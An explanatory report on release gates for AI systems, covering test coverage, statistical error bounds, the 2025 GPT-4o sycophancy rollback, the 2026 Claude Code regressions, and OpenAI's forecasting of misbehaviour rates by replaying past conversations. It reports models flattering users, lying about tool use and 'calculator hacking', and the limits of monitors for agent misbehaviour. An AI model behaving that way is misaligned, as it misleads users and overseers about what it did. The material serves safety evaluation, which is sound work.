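# Evaluation gates for AI systems: coverage, baselines, regression criteria and evaluation after launch

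## What an evaluation gate decides

An evaluation gate is a rule for deciding, from test results, whether to release a new version of an AI system to its users. Teams that run chatbots, coding assistants and similar products change them often, and a change can improve some answers and make others worse. To set up a gate, a team decides in advance which tests to run, what results to require, and what to do when a result falls short.

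The idea of an evaluation gate comes from software engineering. Programmers rerun a collection of tests after each change to check that whatever worked before still works. They call this regression testing, and they call anything that has stopped working a regression. The method suits programs that always return the same output for the same input, because a single failed test is then good evidence of a fault. It suits trained models less well, because their behaviour comes from data and nobody can write down in advance every output they should produce.

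*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests for machine-learning products, based on Google's experience. One is a gate in which an automated system must "either bless the model or veto it" after training and before the model serves real traffic. Others check that the model is first tried on a small share of traffic (a canary) and that the team has practised returning quickly to the previous version. The checklist also includes scoring important parts of the inputs separately, since accuracy can rise 1% overall while falling 50% in one country. Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen Google teams and found that no test was used by more than 80% of them.

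Similar checks now run on products built from large language models. GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines*, from a company that makes tools for programmers, describe how to run an evaluation as part of a proposed code change. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* gives a sample configuration that starts the tests whenever someone proposes to edit an agent's instructions, and again every night. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as editing files.)

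### The parts of a gate

The *system* is everything that shapes an output: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompts, tools and settings, the surrounding software and the serving hardware. The *candidate* is the new version a team is considering for release. The *incumbent* is the version now in use, which the team can return to.

An *evaluation suite* is the full set of tests that the team runs on a candidate, and each test case is an *item*. For a writing assistant, an item might be a request to turn down a wedding invitation politely in under 80 words. A *grader* is whatever scores the output. A short program could count the words, but a person or another model would have to judge the politeness. A *slice* is a named part of the inputs that gets its own score, such as all the items in Portuguese. Because a language model can answer the same request differently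 each time, evaluators often make several attempts at each item. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a *trial*.

### One update, from training to rollback

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one change that went wrong, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its ChatGPT assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update of this kind passed through roughly these stages:

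1. Engineers tested adjustments to the training one by one and then combined them into a single candidate. A bad result could keep an adjustment out.
2. They ran the candidate on datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Poor scores could send it back.
3. Staff experts spent time talking with it, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Their objections could count against a launch, but no rule made them binding.
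4. Safety evaluations came with a bar that the candidate had to clear. Most of them concerned direct harm by a malicious user, and some covered questions about suicide or health.
5. A small number of users received the candidate in an A/B test, which compares versions on real traffic. The team looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and could still stop.
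6. The team released the candidate to everyone and watched the results. From here a bad result could only trigger a return to the incumbent.

The April candidate's offline scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the process included no evaluation of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and launched. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the team could see that the model was validating doubts and fuelling anger. That night the team changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) as a stopgap. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

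Stages 2 and 4 are mostly *offline* evaluation, in which the team runs the candidate on inputs it has stored or written, and no user depends on the answers. Stage 5 is *live* evaluation, in which real users depend on the answers. According to Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, offline tests are repeatable, harm no user and can run on every change, but they create false confidence if the items do not resemble real use. A/B tests, according to the same guide, measure what happens to actual users, but they need enough traffic and take days or weeks. Breck and colleagues suggest serving a deliberately weakened model to a few users to see whether the live measures fall along with the offline score. If they do not, a better offline score is poor evidence that the product has improved.

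Live results can also mislead. In the GPT-4o case, the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people may well like flattering answers.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Unlike the GPT-4o update, many damaging changes involve no new training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three such changes to the company's coding assistant, all from March and April 2026.

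In one change, on March 4, the company lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the interface look frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had given slightly weaker results with much less delay. Users noticed the weaker results, and the company reversed the decision on April 7. In another change, on April 16, the company added a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. The remaining change was a caching bug that made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Code reviews,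 automated tests and staff use did not catch it.

Server faults can also change a model's output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. A separate compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Anthropic missed these problems in its benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

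*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) gives a smaller example of a gate catching such a change. A prompt edit deleted a policy reminder, the measured rate of policy violations rose from 0.00 to 0.12, and the remedy was to restore the old prompt.

Providers can also change a model without telling the companies that rent it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 prompts by hand on several Claude models. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain the failure. They acknowledge that deployers often cannot tell the two apart.

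An evaluation gate that applies only to new model weights leaves changes to most of the system untested. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic committed to running a broad suite of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### Benchmarks, monitors and progress metrics

Much of what people call evaluation does not block a release. A benchmark is a shared set of items for ranking models, and a high rank does not settle whether a particular product is ready. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) makes this distinction and describes a gate for a marketing assistant. The test suite runs each time programmers merge new code and returns one of three verdicts: promote, hold for human review, or roll back. Over 38 runs, it marked two builds for rollback.

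A monitor checks the version already in use. Software that detects changes in outputs is useful, but Chishti and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide which changes matter, how much change is tolerable and what to do about it. A progress metric is a score that a team tracks over time but doesn't use to block a release. In 2025, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination (confidently stating made-up information) and deception mostly as progress metrics.

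The same test items can serve any of these purposes, and their purpose can change. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate so that engineers have something to improve, from regression evaluations, which a system should pass nearly every time. Once a capability evaluation reaches a high pass rate, it can join the regression suite.

Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026) that the main purpose of a test suite is to give confidence that a change has not made an agent worse overall. But they advise against blocking a code change because of one noisy run, and prefer to track pass rates over large batches. That seems sensible for a programmer's daily edits, though tracking pass rates amounts to a gate only if someone has also agreed what pass rate will stop a release.

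### False release and false hold

A gate can fail in two ways. A *false release* lets a harmful version through, as in April 2025. A *false hold* stops a sound one. False holds get less attention, since no user complains about an improvement that never arrived, but they also cost something. How much each error costs depends on the product:

| | Writing assistant | Medical tool |
|---|---|---|
| False release | Clumsy or flattering drafts until the team restores the incumbent; most users can see the fault and rewrite | A clinician may act on a wrong dose or a missing warning; a rollback does not undo the injury |
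| False hold | Users wait longer for better drafts | Patients stay exposed to errors that the candidate would have fixed |

These costs explain why two teams can look at the same evidence and reasonably do opposite things. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that the candidate is harmful. Let *R* be the cost of a false release and *H* the cost of a false hold. Releasing has an expected cost of *pR*, and holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. Releasing is the cheaper choice when

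*p* < *H* / (*R* + *H*).

Suppose the tests leave a 5% chance of harm. If a false release of the writing assistant costs four times as much as a false hold, the limit is 1/5, or 20%, and the team should release. If the ratio for the medical tool is 99 to 1, the limit is 1% and the team should hold. The medical answer can flip, however. If the incumbent itself makes dangerous mistakes, delay becomes expensive. At a ratio of 9 to 1 the limit rises to 10%, and releasing is again the better choice. (All these ratios are invented, and real teams seldom have good estimates of them.)

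Factories faced the same two errors when they began accepting or rejecting whole shipments based on a sample. *Acceptance Sampling (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, calls them consumer risk (a bad shipment passes) and producer risk (a good shipment fails). NIST, the US standards agency, explains how to design a sampling plan around two defect levels, one the producer should be able to ship and one the consumer would find unacceptable.

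The arithmetic carries over to a simple gate. Take a suite of 100 items and a rule that the candidate passes with at most two failures. Call a candidate sound if it fails on 1% of such inputs and harmful if it fails on 5%. If the items are independent random draws from real use, then:

| Items | Failures allowed | Chance of stopping the sound candidate | Chance of passing the harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
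| 100 | 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 100 | 1 | 26% | 4% |
| 200 | 4 | 5% | 3% |

A stricter rule on the same items reduces false releases but causes many more false holds. In this example, reducing both errors requires more items.

### What "certified" can mean

When a candidate passes its gate, the team can defend only a narrow claim about a named version, a declared set of tests and a stated error rate. For the simple gate above, the claim might be: "Build 412, with prompt 37 and medium reasoning effort, failed two of the 100 items in the June suite. A version that fails on 5% of such inputs would pass this test 12% of the time."

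The claim has to identify the version by more than the model's name. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all relevant settings. The network, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, also warns that faulty serving can change a model's behaviour with little effect on overall scores. If the team later changes the prompt, the claim no longer covers what users receive. Customers of a hosted model may be unable to make the claim properly, because providers rarely publish identifiers detailed enough to specify an exact version.

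Teams tend to leave out the error rate. Chishti and colleagues say they set their pass marks by intuition, and warn that strict marks can raise too many false alarms while lenient ones can hide serious regressions. GitLab advises setting thresholds in advance where possible, but acknowledges that a team using a new kind of measure may have to wait for users' reactions before setting one.

The declared set of tests is the biggest limit on what passing the gate shows. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o did well on the tests OpenAI had chosen, but adding any number of math or coding questions would not have exposed its tendency to flatter users.

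## What an evaluation suite covers and what it misses

Coverage is the share of a declared set that a suite tests. A coverage figure means little until the team names the set, and most AI products have four sets worth naming:

- *Written requirements* are the rules that the system should follow, such as a refund policy or the instructions in its own prompt.
- *Real use* is what people actually ask for, weighted by how often they ask for it.
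- *Known failures* are faults that the team has already found, in testing or after release.
- *Configurations* are the combinations of settings, languages, devices and session states in which the system runs.

In an invented example, an online shop is testing a customer-service assistant. The shop's policy has ten rules, and the team writes four test items for each. Every item is a single question, typed in English into a new chat on the website.

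| Declared set | Size | What the 40 items test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | 10 rules | 10 rules | 100% |
| Real use | 5,000 conversations from last month | Types of request found in 2,100 of them | 42% |
| Known failures | 8 logged faults | 2 faults | 25% |
| Configurations | 12 (three languages, website or phone, new or resumed chat) | 1 configuration | 8% |

The suite has no item for the most common request, "Where is my parcel?", because no rule mentions it. If an update breaks Spanish chats that customers resume the next day, all 40 items can still pass. Another 100 items about refunds would not change any figure in the table.

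The figures also depend on how finely the team divides each set. If the team counts the refund rule as six separate requirements, the policy has 15 requirements. The four refund items can test at most four of those six, so coverage drops to at most 87%.

Covering the written requirements seems to help tests catch faults, at least in programming. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measured how much of a written programming task a set of tests exercised. With only three tests, full coverage raised the chance of catching a fault by 7 to 9 percentage points compared with no coverage. The gain vanished with larger sets because they usually caught the fault anyway.

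An evaluation suite can easily miss how people actually use a system. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions people had actually asked chatbots. The benchmarks mostly tested knowledge of scientific facts, while users wanted broader, practical help and structured explanations.

Collecting real conversations doesn't necessarily fix this. The benchmark WildBench draws on more than a million chat logs and includes conversations of up to five turns, but it scores only a single response. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses WildBench to argue that a benchmark's design, more than the source of its data, determines which parts of an interaction it tests. If the shop took only the opening question from each of its 5,000 conversations, it would have realistic questions but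 learn nothing about the assistant's fourth reply.

### Code coverage and the finding of faults

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether coverage predicts how many faults a suite will find. Their usual measure is code coverage, the share of a program that the tests run. It can be measured in individual instructions (statement coverage) or in the branches the program can take (decision coverage). A test can't find a fault in code it never runs, and it can miss one in code it does run if it doesn't check the result.

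In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites by randomly sampling the existing tests of five large Java programs. They made thousands of small deliberate changes to the programs, called mutants, and counted how many each suite caught. Bigger suites tended to cover more code and catch more mutants. But among suites of equal size, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with mutants caught, and stricter kinds of coverage did no better. They recommend using coverage to find under-tested code but not as a quality target.

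Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, object to comparing random test suites of equal size. For one of the 231 real faults they studied, 91% of random suites containing a tenth of the available tests caught the fault. With so little variation between suites, they calculate that the correlation between test adequacy and detection of that fault could not have exceeded 0.56.

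They built suites one test at a time instead, adding a test only if it covered something new. These suites caught more faults than random suites of the same size. Once the tests had covered all the code they could, it helped to choose further tests by the mutants they caught. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, because coverage helps a team choose its next test but is a poor measure of the finished suite.

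Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined 101,123 tests written by 11 language models. Some coverage measures helped to show which models wrote better tests when the original code was sound and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, but coverage was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug. The first case applies to a release gate only to the extent that the current version is sound.

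High coverage is also easy to reach. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage was close to 100% while the share of mutants caught varied widely, and the correlation between them was 0.11. Results from actual releases are no more encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study of 100 open-source Java projects that found no significant link between a project's code coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. (Projects differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.)

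### Coverage inside a neural network

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines of code. Inputs differ in how strongly they activate the network's internal units, or neurons. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that the test inputs activate beyond a chosen threshold. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary test sets left a lot unexplored.

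Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as activated. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a six-neuron network whose coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

One study tested whether raising neuron coverage helps test suites find defects. It generated 2,095 suites designed to increase coverage in eight networks that classified images or steered a car. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. The altered images in the suites also tended to look less natural.

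Two other papers reported similar results. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found a correlation of −0.54 between a more elaborate coverage measure and the share of error-revealing inputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage measures are not good indicators of fault detection.

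Some of the measures are inconsistent. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, examined a leading one that gives higher scores to a wider spread of neuron outputs. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger suite appears to cover less. The measure's inventors tried to avoid this by counting only tests that raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the tests lowered the score by up to 10.4%.

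Kim and colleagues also point out a limitation of the evidence against neuron coverage. Most studies count only adversarial examples as faults. These are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. Mistakes on ordinary inputs have had much less attention. A suite made entirely of adversarial images might expose many faults and still leave normal use untested.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more recent method, meant to make internal coverage readable. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, covered step-by-step mathematics very well and the refusal of inappropriate requests very badly. A team could use a list like this to find ideas for new test items. Given the record of neuron coverage,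 though, it would be unwise to treat the score as a measure of how many faults the suite will find.

### Failures that nobody has seen

Suppose a team tests *n* conversations, drawn independently and at random from real use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

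When a sample of n conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (often called the rule of three). A sample of 300 conversations with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a sample this size includes a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.003% |
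| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 10% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

A service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce the failure in the last column about once a day. A test of a million conversations would probably miss it.

The shop can't apply the rule to its 40 items, because the team wrote them to match the policy instead of drawing them from real use. Running 30 items ten times each doesn't produce 300 independent samples either. If a grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Clinical trials can miss side effects in the same way, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess trials, advises readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero.

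Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no harmful answers, should change a team's beliefs about a model. Suppose the team wants to know whether the model produces harmful answers at a given rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 458 clean prompts favour the lower rate by ten to one. If it is 0.1%, 520 clean prompts, the size of the public AdvBench set, favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to one. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts change the odds by less than a factor of two.

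For rare harms, then, a more skilful search provides more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, imagines an attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. In deciding whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, one failure of that attack is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response. The success rates are illustrative, and a real team would have to estimate both. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however often it succeeds.

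Teams can also estimate how much of real use they have yet to see. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Let *N* be the number of observations and *N*₁ the number of types that have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new type is

*N*₁ / *N*.

This is because, if one observation is removed from the sample at random, the chance that its type appears nowhere in the rest is exactly *N*₁/*N*. If the shop sorts its 5,000 conversations by type of request and finds 150 types that occurred only once, it should expect about 3% of new conversations to bring a type of request it has never seen.

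The estimate assumes that conversations are independent and that usage patterns stay the same. A Christmas sale or a product recall would break both assumptions. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts conversations into types. If every conversation is its own type, the estimate is 100%, and if there are only three broad categories, it will probably be zero. The estimate measures only how common the unseen requests are, so the missing 3% could be harmless questions about gift wrapping or could include a customer whose new heater is giving off smoke.

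### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

The three Claude Code changes of March and April 2026 got past testing for different reasons.

Anthropic's tests had shown slightly weaker results with the lower default reasoning effort before release. When users complained, the company added a notice at startup and made the effort setting easier to change, but most people stayed on the default. It eventually restored high effort as the default and set an even higher default for the newer Opus 4.7.

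The tests mainly lacked coverage of real use. They could measure a small average loss in quality, but not how much that loss would matter to people doing difficult work. More test items might not have changed the decision, since the team already knew quality would fall a little.

The caching bug exposed a gap in configuration coverage. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. It also caches recent input, which makes the next request cheaper. The cached copy would be gone after an hour without activity anyway, so on March 26 engineers introduced a change that cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for that long. This was supposed to happen once, when the user came back, but the bug made it happen again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message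 while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning about the current task.

The assistant became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also made requests keep missing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

To catch this bug, a test had to leave a session idle for more than an hour, resume it and then continue for several turns. Even that might not have worked inside the company, because an internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed the model's thinking hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. They later gave the faulty code to their automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code repositories,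 but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

The length limit in the prompt exposed another gap in coverage of real use. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 was wordy, but it also affected two older models. The broader suite later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One small drop among many evaluations could be chance, but that is less likely when two models show it. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it also mattered which configurations the suite covered.

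The three changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The first complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had moved from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. InfoQ also states that internal evaluations caught none of the three problems, but this overstates the failure in the case of reasoning effort.

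A list of known failures can include these faults only now that they have been discovered. One new item might leave a session idle for 61 minutes, resume it, and check five turns later whether the assistant remembers why it made its first edit.

### Whether coverage can be certified

To certify that a suite covers everything that matters, a team would have to defend four premises:

1. *The team can list the whole set.* This is easy for written requirements and logged failures. Configurations multiply quickly, since ten on/off settings produce 1,024 combinations. For real use there is no complete list, only a sample.
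2. *Each item tests what it claims to test.* People can check this by reading the items and their graders, though it takes work. An item about refunds may miss most of the exceptions, just as a test can run a line of code without checking the result.
3. *The set contains everything that matters.* No amount of counting can show this. Before March 26, a list of Claude Code's session states would have had little reason to include an hour of inactivity.
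4. *The set is still current.* This holds until customers, products or the system change, so any certificate needs a date.

The third premise fails. A team can certify that its June suite tests all ten rules in version 4 of the policy, in English, in new chats on the website, but not that the suite covers everything important. It can give a Good–Turing estimate of the share of real use it hasn't seen, with the assumptions stated.

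Even the narrow certificate may do harm, because a manager who sees "10 out of 10" may assume that the assistant is safe to release. The Python suites, for example, had nearly full line coverage, which would have looked excellent on a dashboard even though their fault detection was very uneven.

A team can act on a gap in coverage only if someone has recorded it. If the certificate adds "not tested: resumed chats in Spanish", the shop can write the missing test items, keep those chats on the incumbent, watch them closely after release or knowingly accept the risk. The list of gaps is therefore more useful than the percentage, provided that it appears next to the result and somebody is responsible for each entry.

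### How suites age

A suite can lose value even if nobody edits it. One cause is *saturation*, when every version passes. In the marketing assistant's gate that Maiorano describes, the score for remembering context stayed at 100% in all 38 runs, so it never helped distinguish good builds from bad ones. A saturated item can still catch a sudden break, which is enough for a regression test, but it can't show an improvement or a loss on harder questions of the same kind.

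Items can also leak into a model's training data. Public benchmarks are especially likely to leak because people post the questions and answers online. A private suite can leak too, if the team trains on logs that include its own test runs. A candidate that was trained on the answers may beat an incumbent that wasn't, without being any better for users. Teams can check for this by rewriting the items with new names and numbers and seeing whether the score drops.

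Tuning to the test also inflates scores, even without a leak. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 20 have a true pass rate of 80% and their scores vary independently, the winner will score about 87% on average. The extra seven points are luck and will disappear on new items. The effect is smaller when scores are correlated, as they usually are to some extent on shared items. A team can guard against this by holding back some items until it has chosen a candidate, though each later decision based on those items weakens the protection.

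The obvious remedy for an ageing suite is to keep adding items. Maiorano drew new ones from staff conversations, failures the gate had caught and newly invented attacks, and the main suite grew from 59 items to 133 in four weeks. Over the same period, the task success rate fell from 100% in most of the early runs to 95.5% and 98.5% in the two runs with 133 items. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder tests. That is plausible, but the assistant was also changing, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. Running an earlier build on the new items would help to distinguish the two effects.

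## Testing a new model on past conversations

In a method it calls *deployment simulation*, OpenAI takes past conversations between users and its current model and has the new model write the next reply. A team that writes its own test items has to guess what users will ask, and this method avoids much of that guessing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after three releases. By the time OpenAI published the work in June 2026, it had started using the method in its safety reviews.

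### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the incumbent is GPT-5.2 and the candidate is GPT-5.4. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The team samples user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2.
2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discards everything after that.
3. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in software that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
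4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. The team adds anything important to its list and freezes a grader for each kind. The graders are written instructions to another model, which labels the replies.
6. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for real use.
7. If the team releases GPT-5.4, it runs the same graders on real conversations. It checks whether the list was missing anything, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the numbers were.

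Freezing the graders prevents a change in grading from looking like a change in the model.

The method tests only one reply per conversation. Simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, but a single reply can't show how a user and the candidate influence each other over time. The incumbent also wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the tests may miss a candidate's tendency to become more flattering as a chat goes on.

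### Coverage as a question of sample size

A random sample of real messages contains common requests in roughly the right proportions, without anyone having to list them. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage then depends mostly on how many replies the team simulates and how sensitive the audit is. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of replies, the team simulates *n* replies, and the audit recognises each occurrence with probability *s*, the expected number of cases found is

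*n* × *p* × *s*.

A fault in one of every 20,000 replies would appear about ten times in 200,000 replies, and an audit that recognises 30% of cases would find about three of them. If the audit doesn't recognise the behaviour as a fault, it will find none, and a larger sample won't help. For example, replaying past conversations would have tested the April 2025 version of GPT-4o on realistic requests, but the audit would still have had to treat flattery as a fault.

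An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after launch found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated how common a new fault would have to be for them to expect the audit to find it. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the audit would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times. A fault with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten different new faults at that rate, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

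OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some evidence about sensitivity from a monitor that rates coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI took cases rated 3 and removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate an unforeseen fault. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they might never have looked at many of the cases in this test. OpenAI was developing further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

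When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the audit also found a fault that really was new. The model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. The researchers describe this evidence as limited because it concerns a single, fairly common fault.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, including harassment, help with violent crime and lying about tool use.

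The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The main forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, though they were finished after launch.

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. In 13 cases across the three releases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the existing tests did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, including deception and similar behaviour,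 the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

The gap between 92% and 54% depends on very few cases. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the tests predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the existing tests score 7 out of 10. The simulation was still useful where the existing tests were saturated.

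OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in the predicted rates. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would make the forecast either 15 or about 7.

A much cheaper forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

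| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

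The simulation did better when behaviour changed more. It predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, but a team learns which categories changed only after launch. Before the launch of GPT-5.4, a team would have seen eight forecasts that differed at least 1.5-fold from the GPT-5.2 rate. Five had the direction right. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, predicted a fall where the real rate rose. Relying on those three forecasts at the gate would have made a false release more likely.

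The simulation also estimated rates better than the Challenging Prompts tests in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results, although the corrections made their method look worse.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. The researchers separated these causes by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, once it was in use. That gives

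forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations ÷ real rate).

The first factor on the right shows the effect of using older messages. The second shows the effect of the environment, since the model and the messages are the same. The two effects can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that either is small.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this difference.

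Messages also change over time. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but the researchers now think it would probably be better to sample only the most recent conversations.

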